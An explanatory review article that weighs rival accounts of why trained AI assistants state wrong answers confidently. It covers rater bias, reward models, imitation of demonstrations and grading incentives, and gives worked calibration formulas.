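# Why trained assistants are overconfident: rater preference and its rival explanations

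## Confident errors and the stages of training

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. They often state wrong answers to factual questions as confidently as right ones. Researchers call an assistant overconfident when it shows more certainty than its accuracy warrants. The usual explanation is that the people who rate answers during training prefer assertive ones, and that training amplifies this preference. Three rival explanations each attribute overconfidence to a different part of the process of building an assistant.

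In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for, as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). GPT-5 offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up. None of the assistants said that it did not know or asked where the abbreviation came from. GPT-5 did note that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but this only expressed doubt about which meaning was intended, and it still presented an invented phrase as a common one.

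### Three things called overconfidence

Studies of overconfidence measure different things. The simplest is answering when the assistant should have abstained, for example by saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint from Kalai's group, gives a clear example. The prompt asked an open-source model for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

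Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how readers respond to hedges, which signal doubt ("I think", "perhaps"), and boosters, which signal certainty ("I'm sure"). They showed 25 participants in the United States the opening words of answers to hard questions about capital cities, with the answer itself cut off, and asked whether they would rely on it or look it up. Participants chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening contained a booster, and equally often when it was a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When it contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. An answer can therefore come across as confident simply because it lacks a hedge. Zhou and colleagues also prompted nine models to signal their certainty on multiple-choice exam questions, and 47% of the answers with a booster were wrong.

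The remaining sense concerns probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probability inside the model from the confidence that it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"). The internal figure for an answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

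An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. To adjust for length, researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which gives the geometric mean per token. A model is overconfident when its probabilities, internal or stated, exceed the share of answers it gets right.

A model's wording can be overconfident even when its probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose a model has no information about when a certain woman was born and gives each date the same probability, 1/365. That probability is exactly right, because over many such people, whatever date the model picks will be correct about once in 365 times. But if the model answers "She was born on 7 March," it makes a flat statement when it should have abstained, and the reader cannot see the 1/365. The three birthdays in the preprint look like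 draws from a spread-out distribution of this kind, though three draws cannot establish it. A model can also hedge its wording when its probabilities are overconfident. For example, it might say "I think it's Canberra" but give 0.95 to answers of that sort and get only 70% of them right.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared a model's uncertainty with the doubt it expresses. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and computed how widely the answers scattered across the groups. A second model scored how much doubt the wording expressed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the correlation between scatter and expressed doubt was 0.59 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, but only 0.05 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things. Part of that drop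 is probably an artefact. Llama declined 43% of the PopQA questions, and when every sample is a refusal, all the samples mean the same, so the scatter is low while the expressed doubt is high. But the artefact does not explain the large group of wrong answers for which the samples disagreed widely and the wording expressed little or no doubt.

Studies define "confident error" differently because they use different measures. Researchers who study tone count wrong answers that contain a booster or lack a hedge. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares models before and after assistant training, counts wrong answers whose geometric-mean token probability is at least 0.95, whatever their wording.

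### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it holds with 70% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues use the old comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Calibration describes a set of many answers rather than any single one, and it is separate from accuracy. The model that guesses birthdays with 1/365 confidence, for example, is perfectly calibrated even though it is almost always wrong.

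The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total.

For example, 100 answers might fall into two confidence bins. The upper bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90. Of these, 42 are right, so accuracy is 0.70 and confidence exceeds it by 0.20. The lower bin holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.60. Of these, 22 are right, so accuracy is 0.55 and confidence exceeds it by 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, which here means that confidence is 14 percentage points too high on average.

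However, the formula drops the sign of each gap. If 26 of the 40 answers in the lower bin were right instead of 22, its accuracy would be 0.65 and the model would be underconfident there, but the ECE would still be 0.14. To tell whether a high ECE reflects overconfidence, a reader also needs to know the signs of the gaps.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 answers in this altered example go into a single bin, the ECE falls to 0.10 because the two errors partly cancel. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can bring its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which would not help a user decide which answers to trust.

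### How developers train an assistant

Most commercial developers do not publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does, so its Olmo 3 models make a good worked example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data used at each stage of training.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. For Olmo 3, this was up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and similar text. The model is trained to predict the next token, and its loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a phrase continues with a certain word in nine texts out of ten, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 0.9, so this objective favours probabilities that match frequencies. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant.

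The boundary between base training and the stages that follow is not always clean. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a later, 100-billion-token phase of base training to prepare the model for those stages. A comparison that starts from such a base model may therefore miss some of the effect of assistant-style data.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. The loss is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of answers instead of documents. People wrote many of the demonstrations for early assistants. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, other language models generated most of them, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The smaller Olmo 3 Think model trained on about 2.3 million examples. The training set included both the facts and the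 way the models that generated the examples stated them.

Preference tuning trains an assistant on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgment of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses these judgments to train a reward model to score answers as human raters would, then adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

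The judgments need not come from people. For each of 200,000 prompts, the Olmo 3 Think team used an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as the preferred one and an answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as the rejected one, without having a rater compare them. If confident errors become more common at this stage of Olmo 3's training, human raters' preferences cannot be the direct cause, though they might have had an indirect effect through the training of the Qwen models.

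Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards correctness instead of judged quality. On mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 checking program compares the model's final answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes each one more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If two answers in a group of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. Under this correctness-only reward, "I don't know" also gets −0.25 because it doesn't match the reference. On general chat, where there is often nothing to check against, Olmo 3 uses another language model to grade the answers.

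Developers also choose among versions of a model. They train several, save checkpoints (copies of the model at one point in its training), test them on benchmarks and keep the best. For the supervised stage of the larger Olmo 3 Think, the team tried four learning rates, compared the results on its benchmark suite, tested the candidates with what it calls "vibe-test" questions, and merged two checkpoints into the one it kept. This selection happens after each stage of training, and it determines which weights are kept without updating them. Most of the scores in such suites are shares of correct answers, a form of binary grading in which a right answer earns 1 and anything else, including an abstention, earns 0.

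Published comparisons of models seldom include calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They present this as an illustration, not a survey, and developers may measure calibration without publishing the results.

Some developers depart from the conventional order of training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their checkpoints, including Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, and RL-Zero, a variant of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT. These departures help separate the effects of stages that otherwise always come in the same order.

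### Four explanations and where they apply

Each explanation of overconfidence puts the main cause at a different point in this process.

- Rater preference, at preference tuning: people mark down answers that hedge, and training on their judgments teaches the assistant to leave the hedges out.
- Imitation, at the demonstrations: example answers state facts plainly, including facts that the base model never learned, so the model learns to answer plainly whether or not it has the information.
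- Inheritance, at pretraining: the corpus contains habits of assertion and a great many facts too rare to learn, so the model produces plausible falsehoods before anyone trains it as an assistant (Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors).
- Grading, at reinforcement learning and again at selection: where abstentions and errors both earn zero, a guess can only help the score.

Zhou and colleagues give the best-known version of the rater account, which traces overconfidence to RLHF. Kalai and colleagues combine two of the rival explanations, arguing that the errors originate in pretraining and persist because of grading.

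All four explanations could be true at once. Pretraining could produce the invented birthday, demonstrations could teach the model to reply in a full, flat sentence, raters could penalize "I think", and benchmarks could lead a developer to release the version that guesses. How much each contributes may well differ between abstention, tone and probability. A rater who dislikes hedges first affects wording, while a reward for right answers affects whether the model answers at all. The contributions also need not add up to 100%. A confidently worded error requires both a wrong answer and a missing hedge, so removing the cause of either prevents it. If two experiments each removed a different one of these causes, each cause could appear to account for the whole effect.

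## The case that human raters prefer assertive answers

According to the rater account, raters favour assertive answers, a reward model learns this preference from their judgments, and training against the reward model makes the assistant more assertive. These steps follow the RLHF procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most measurements of the steps date from 2023 and 2024.

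The 2025 essay *The Polite Liar* states without qualification that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over a hedged but accurate one. It cites a 2020 paper on summarisation for this. Experiments support the narrower claim that raters overlook errors in assertive text and mildly disfavour hedges.

### Raters overlook errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers and measured how many factual errors raters noticed. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and baseline answers were generated without one. Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and marked whether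 each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Tone of the answers | Share that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Share that the researchers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers, a fifth in baseline answers and about a tenth in assertive ones. The researchers' figures are rough, because the 300 answers covered five styles. Each rate therefore rests on about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three of them. Hosking and colleagues also concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.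 But the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% for assertive answers is too wide for the small sample to explain.

A rater can reward a confident error either because they miss the error or because they like the assertive tone. A rater who cares only about accuracy will still reward confident errors if they believe confident statements. Giving that rater the right answer would solve the problem, but it would not help with a rater who knows the answer is wrong and still likes how it sounds.

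The evidence that raters like an assertive tone is harder to interpret. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the same answers for overall quality and for assertiveness, and the two scores correlated at 0.68. Cautious answers got the lowest quality scores, and assertive ones scored slightly above the baseline. However, the prompt for cautious answers also told the models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, which made the content worse. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command model replied that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater could mark that answer down without disliking expressions of doubt. Hosking and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may also seem more assertive.

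Their data show a clearer penalty for declining to answer. In an earlier part of the study, they used 900 answers written without tone instructions to estimate how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This is probably in part because refusals are obvious, while factual errors take work to find. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers agreed at 0.94 about refusals and 0.64 about factual errors. The refusal category seems to have included some admissions of ignorance, because the instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Training an assistant on such scores would therefore encourage it to answer when it should abstain, regardless of how raters judged hedges such as "perhaps".

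Raters' judgments also depend on the task they have just done and the instructions the developer gives them. Crowdworkers who had just gone through the checklist of errors gave quality scores that tracked those errors more closely than did the scores of people who rated only quality. InstructGPT is a counterexample to the simple chain from rater preference to overconfidence. Scale AI's *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022), a write-up of a talk by the project's Long Ouyang, lists inappropriate hedging among the model's odd behaviours. OpenAI had told its labellers to reward epistemic humility, and the InstructGPT paper suggests that the reward model may therefore have learned to score hedges highly.

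### The bias in preference data is small

To look for a preference in the judgments themselves, Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and boosters in four public datasets of answer pairs: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and its summaries with feedback, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" conversations, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, whose name suggests that machines rather than people produced its preferences. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Since each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, a text with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time.

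Zhou and colleagues found boosters in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected texts, though they had expected more in the chosen texts. A text with a booster was therefore chosen about 48% of the time. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with boosters. They chose text with hedges 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with boosters. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

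Even this small bias may overstate how much raters dislike hedging itself, because the counts do not control for whether an answer was right. If the models that wrote the answers hedged more often when they were wrong, raters who rejected wrong answers would also reject more hedged ones, even if they did not mind hedging.

The size of the bias may also depend on whose judgments a dataset includes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not reflect stable preferences. In the data they examined, removing raters who judged inconsistently flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They studied judgments of harm, not assertiveness, but similar filtering could easily shift a bias of half a percentage point. Zhou and colleagues report that their differences are statistically significant, which makes chance in the sample of texts an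 unlikely explanation but is little evidence that the raters were consistent.

The format of the question put to raters could also matter. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a position paper on annotator disagreement, argues that pairwise comparison tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers, and recommends adding other kinds of feedback, such as ratings on a scale. It cites earlier work for this claim and does not measure the effect. Hosking and colleagues collected ratings on a scale, and their raters still scored assertive answers higher, so changing the format alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

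Newer experiments have mostly studied people who use answers instead of people who rate them for training. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 participants answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Average confidence rose from 67% to 78% among participants who saw only the answer, and from 69% to 85% among those who also saw the model's stated confidence. The two groups' final accuracy was almost the same, at 69.0% and 69.9%. The stated confidence persuaded people without making them noticeably more accurate, much as assertive wording did in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

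A direct test of this preference would show raters a hedged and an assertive version of the same answer and tell them whether it was right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closest. Its 210 participants judged whether one partner in a puzzle had placed a piece correctly on the other's instruction. Some could see the board, and others had only the partner's messages. With generic messages, participants accepted 79% of correct moves. When the researchers used their knowledge of the errors to decide where to put hedges, that figure fell to 74%, but participants got better at telling right moves from wrong ones, performing about as well as those who could see the board.

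The study also tried hedges that appeared whenever the model's internal uncertainty was high, which was only a weak sign of error. Participants then accepted just 60% of correct moves and did not get a comparable improvement in telling correct moves from incorrect ones. So a rater may have a sound reason to mark down hedges if they carry little information. Marking them down would still teach an assistant to drop hedges, including useful ones.

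### Reward models penalise doubt more heavily than raters do

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on the four datasets. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each followed by the opening of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with boosters 0.82, and openings with hedges −1.86.

The order matches the preference data, but the size does not. The usual way of training a reward model ties the difference between two scores to the probability that a rater picks one answer over the other:

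P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The gap between plain openings and hedges is 5.89, which on this formula means that a rater would pick the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, raters chose hedged text only 9% less often than plain text. That corresponds to a gap of between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on whether the 9% is a ratio or a difference in percentage points.

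Part of the mismatch may come from the test, in which the reward model scored openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them. The model was trained on whole answers, so its scores for fragments may not carry over to whole answers. The scores also differ from how readers respond to confidence. Participants in the capital-city experiment relied about equally on plain openings and openings with boosters, but the reward model's scores for the two differed by more than three points.

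Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided the problem of fragments by scoring complete answers. They used RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better and a worse answer to each question. They made two copies of each answer that differed only in an added line stating a confidence out of 10. One copy stated a random number from 7 to 10 and the other a number from 0 to 3. A reward model built on Llama 3 8B scored the high-confidence copy higher for 2,908 of the better answers and the low-confidence copy higher for 76. For the worse answers, where low confidence would have been appropriate, the split was 2,785 to 177.

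The confidence score could even outweigh the answer's content. Without confidence scores, the same reward model ranked the worse answer above the better one in 514 of nearly 3,000 pairs. When Leng and colleagues gave the worse answer a high confidence score and the better answer a low one, the model ranked the worse answer higher in 1,542 pairs.

These results show a bias in the reward model, not necessarily in its raters. A reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. The developer replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single score, then trains the model on preference pairs. The reward model therefore starts with the associations the SFT model learned from pretraining and demonstrations, and training corrects only those that the preference pairs cover.

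Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain neither requests for confidence scores nor answers that state them. If raters almost never compared "Confidence: 9" with "Confidence: 2", their judgments cannot have directly taught the reward model to favour the 9. The model may have generalised from raters' reactions to confident wording, or it may equally have carried over an association from pretraining text, where high scores usually accompany good things. The test results are consistent with both explanations.

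Some reward models also learn from AI judges, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), where the labelling instructions tell the judges to check whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. A developer could therefore have careful, unbiased raters and still end up with a reward model that favours confidence, or could correct for biased raters by changing how the reward model treats confidence.

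### Whether the bias reaches the assistant

A small bias in the reward can have a large effect on the assistant. In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty when the assistant drifts from the model it started as. If β is the weight on that penalty, the best possible result of training gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for the answer and r(y) is its reward. Suppose that two answers are identical except for a hedge, that the plain one earns 0.1 more, and that β is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of the plain answer over the hedged one by e², or about 7.4. A model that started out hedging one answer in five would end up hedging about one in thirty. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the calculation shows why a slight preference in the data doesn't refute the rater account.

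Zhou and colleagues tested whether assistants change in this way by comparing versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from 2022 and 2023, using the same kind of exam-question prompts as for the nine assistants. The base models used more hedges than boosters, as did text-davinci-002, which the researchers treated as the SFT version of GPT-3. Boosters outnumbered hedges in text-davinci-003, the RLHF version, and in the LLaMA-2 chat models. The researchers concluded that RLHF introduced the preference for boosters.

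The prompts probably explain why this appears to conflict with their finding that raters and the reward model both rank plain text above boosters. The prompts asked for an expression of certainty, so a plain answer would have failed to follow instructions, and the assistants had to choose between a booster and a hedge. Without such a request, the assistants in their study used any marker in only about 5% of answers. A penalty on hedges would thus produce plain assertion in ordinary use and boosters when the prompt asks for an expression of certainty.

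For LLaMA-2, Zhou and colleagues compared base models with chat models that had gone through both SFT and RLHF. The shift could have happened at either stage, so this half of the evidence supports the imitation account as much as the rater account.

In the GPT-3 comparison, raters' tastes had already influenced the middle version, text-davinci-002, so it was not a clean SFT model. According to OpenAI's model index, reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI's Jan Leike described the source of those samples as "a mix of previously trained models" in a reply included in the LessWrong forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. If some of those models had undergone RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their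 habits by imitation. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), text-davinci-002 also descends from code-davinci-002, a model trained on large amounts of computer code, and not from davinci, the base model in the comparison.

The step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 is more informative because OpenAI described the later model as an improved version of the earlier one, trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The reversal appeared at that step but not earlier, when OpenAI trained on the samples that raters liked best. This suggests that the raters' preference was weak or that reinforcement learning amplified it. OpenAI did not publish all the other changes it made between the two models.

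RLHF also doesn't always have this effect. Of the nine assistants that Zhou and colleagues tested, the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model and Claude Instant used more hedges than boosters, and Claude 2 was fairly balanced. Hosking and colleagues did find that Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. They call this result preliminary, since the models differ in much more than RLHF.

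### What happens when the reward model changes

Leng and colleagues provide a better-controlled test, because they trained assistants from the same SFT model with different rewards. They used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, asked for a confidence score with each answer, and measured ECE on six datasets. They report that ordinary RLHF, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation), worsened calibration compared with SFT. Their results table is more mixed, with ECE lower (better) after PPO in 13 of 24 comparisons across two models, six datasets and two prompt styles.

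Much of this is due to accuracy, which often rose during PPO and lowered ECE. The confidence scores had little room to rise. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama SFT model got 12% right when it answered without writing out its working, with an ECE of 0.86. Its average stated confidence was therefore about 98% before any preference tuning, so the raters and the reward model cannot explain that level of confidence. After PPO, the average was about 99%.

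The reward model's bias showed up more clearly when Leng and colleagues asked for confidence scores in some of the training prompts. Ordinary PPO did not include this request. In a second version, they added it to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. The table shows Llama's results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, when the model reasoned before answering. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, so it assumes overconfidence in every bin.

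| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.0% | 0.193 | 90% |
| Ordinary PPO | 73.6% | 0.177 | 91% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 71.9% | 0.265 | 98% |

Here accuracy barely changed, but confidence rose by about eight points over SFT. In Mistral, confidence rose by only about one point. This supports the last step of the chain, from reward model to assistant, at least for stated probabilities in one of the two models.

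Leng and colleagues then changed the reward in two ways. Their first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. They attach high and low confidence scores at random to the preferred answer c and the rejected answer r of each pair, and add a loss that is smallest when high confidence scores well on c and low confidence scores well on r:

L = −log σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) − log σ(R(r, low) − R(r, high))

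R is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function used above to convert score gaps into probabilities. Before this training, the reward model scored the high-confidence copy of a worse answer higher in 2,785 cases and the low-confidence copy higher in 177. After it, the high-confidence copy scored higher in 1,127 cases and the low-confidence copy in 1,855.

The other remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. The program removes the confidence score s (between 0 and 1) from the answer, obtains the reward r̂ for the rest, and compares that with a running average r̄ of recent rewards:

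adjusted reward = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

An answer that scores one point above the average gains 0.8 if the assistant stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For an answer one point below the average, the signs reverse. Stating high confidence therefore increases the reward only when the reward model scores the answer itself above average.

Both remedies reduced ECE. When Llama answered CommonsenseQA questions without reasoning, ECE fell from 0.173 after ordinary PPO to 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C, while accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, stayed close to ordinary PPO's, though one benchmark cannot rule out side effects elsewhere. Neither method needed new judgments from raters. PPO-M used existing judgments of which answer was better and changed only what the reward model learned about confidence scores. To that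 extent, the overconfidence it removed came from how the reward model handled confidence, and developers could correct it without finding raters with different preferences.

Lower ECE did not always mean that confidence scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, PPO-M cut Mistral's ECE from 0.097 to 0.011. But Leng and colleagues also report that the probability of a right answer having a higher confidence score than a wrong one fell from 0.55 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Mistral got 89% of the questions right, so it could achieve both figures by stating roughly 89% confidence every time, the shortcut that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about.

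## The case that assistants copy confident demonstrations

In Leng and colleagues' experiment, Llama was already badly overconfident on school mathematics after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. According to the imitation account, such overconfidence comes from the demonstrations used in fine-tuning.

The account combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the model learns its tone from the demonstrations, which state facts plainly. The second is that the model learns to give specific answers even when it has no information, because it copies demonstrations written by people who knew things it does not. Most of the experiments test the second claim.

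### Why imitation could teach a model to guess

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the knowledge claim in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that works on this graph. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has that fact, so it learns to output a fact it has stored. Another demonstration pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the film wasn't in the pretraining text, the model has no fact to output, but training still pushes it to answer.

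The loss on that demonstration is −log p("Solo" | question). It falls from 4.6 to 2.3 as the model raises the probability of "Solo" from 1% to 10%, whether it has the fact stored or is only getting better at guessing film titles. Probability placed on "I don't know" does not reduce the loss. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two ways a model can respond. It can memorise this one pair, which does little harm but also little good, because the developer wants a skill that carries over to other questions. Or it can generalise and learn to make up answers.

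Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021, in the forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A human demonstrator acts on background information h that the model cannot see. To imitate the demonstrator's actions x, the model has to average over what h might have been:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then treating the guess as an observed fact. The model copies the demonstrator's confidence without having the information that justified it. Gao notes that the opposite error can also occur, where a model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to be too cautious.

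Developers cannot easily avoid the mismatch, because the people who write demonstrations do not know which facts a model has stored. Having another model write the demonstrations does not help. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to make things up more often, since they store fewer facts than ChatGPT.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a prediction that they could test. When a model cannot connect a question to anything it knows, the best it can do is give the same "blind guess" to all such questions:

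P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the response attached to example i, and L is the loss. For SFT, the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the mix of responses in those examples. Suppose a training set has 100 unfamiliar questions, 70 of them answered with a name and 30 with "I don't know". The loss is lowest when the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.3 on every question. If all 100 are answered with names, the best probability for "I don't know" is zero.

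Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D, changing only the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples. For the first model, these responses were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second's towards 50% for B and 50% for C.

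They repeated the test with trivia questions from TriviaQA. As the questions became less familiar, a model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples abstained more often. A control model was trained on just as many "I don't know" responses, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and it abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The model learned when to abstain only if the "I don't know" responses in its training were paired with questions it could not answer.

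This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because only the responses to unfamiliar examples differed between the models. But a model that guesses blindly spreads its probability over many possible answers, as with the invented birthdays, so its internal probabilities can stay well calibrated. The mechanism therefore explains why a model fails to abstain, but does not by itself explain why it would give a wrong answer a probability of 0.95.

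### Forgotten facts and invented ones

Commenters on Goldberg's essay objected that developers usually update all of a model's weights, so the model might learn that the film is called *Solo* without harm. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

They first sorted facts by how reliably PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, could already answer questions about them. For each question they used ten prompts, each with four worked examples, and took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples from each prompt, for a total of 170 attempts. They classed a fact as unknown if every attempt failed (36% of the set) and as highly known if the most probable answer was right under all ten prompts (24%). The rest fell into two grades in between.

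Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model did learn the unknown facts, but much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Accuracy on fresh test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had fitted everything, and accuracy had fallen further the more unknown facts there were. A simple linear formula described the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

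accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples fitted / all examples)

If half the training examples are unknown to the model, fitting all of them should lower its accuracy by about four percentage points. In the dataset with that mix, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were missing from the training data, so learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without knowing the answer, as Schulman argued.

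However, many of the new errors concerned facts that the model had known well. After training on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Blind guessing on unfamiliar questions does not predict this drop. Instead, learning the new facts seems to have damaged the model's knowledge of the old ones.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied this damage in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested on other facts the model had known before training. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy ended at 96%.

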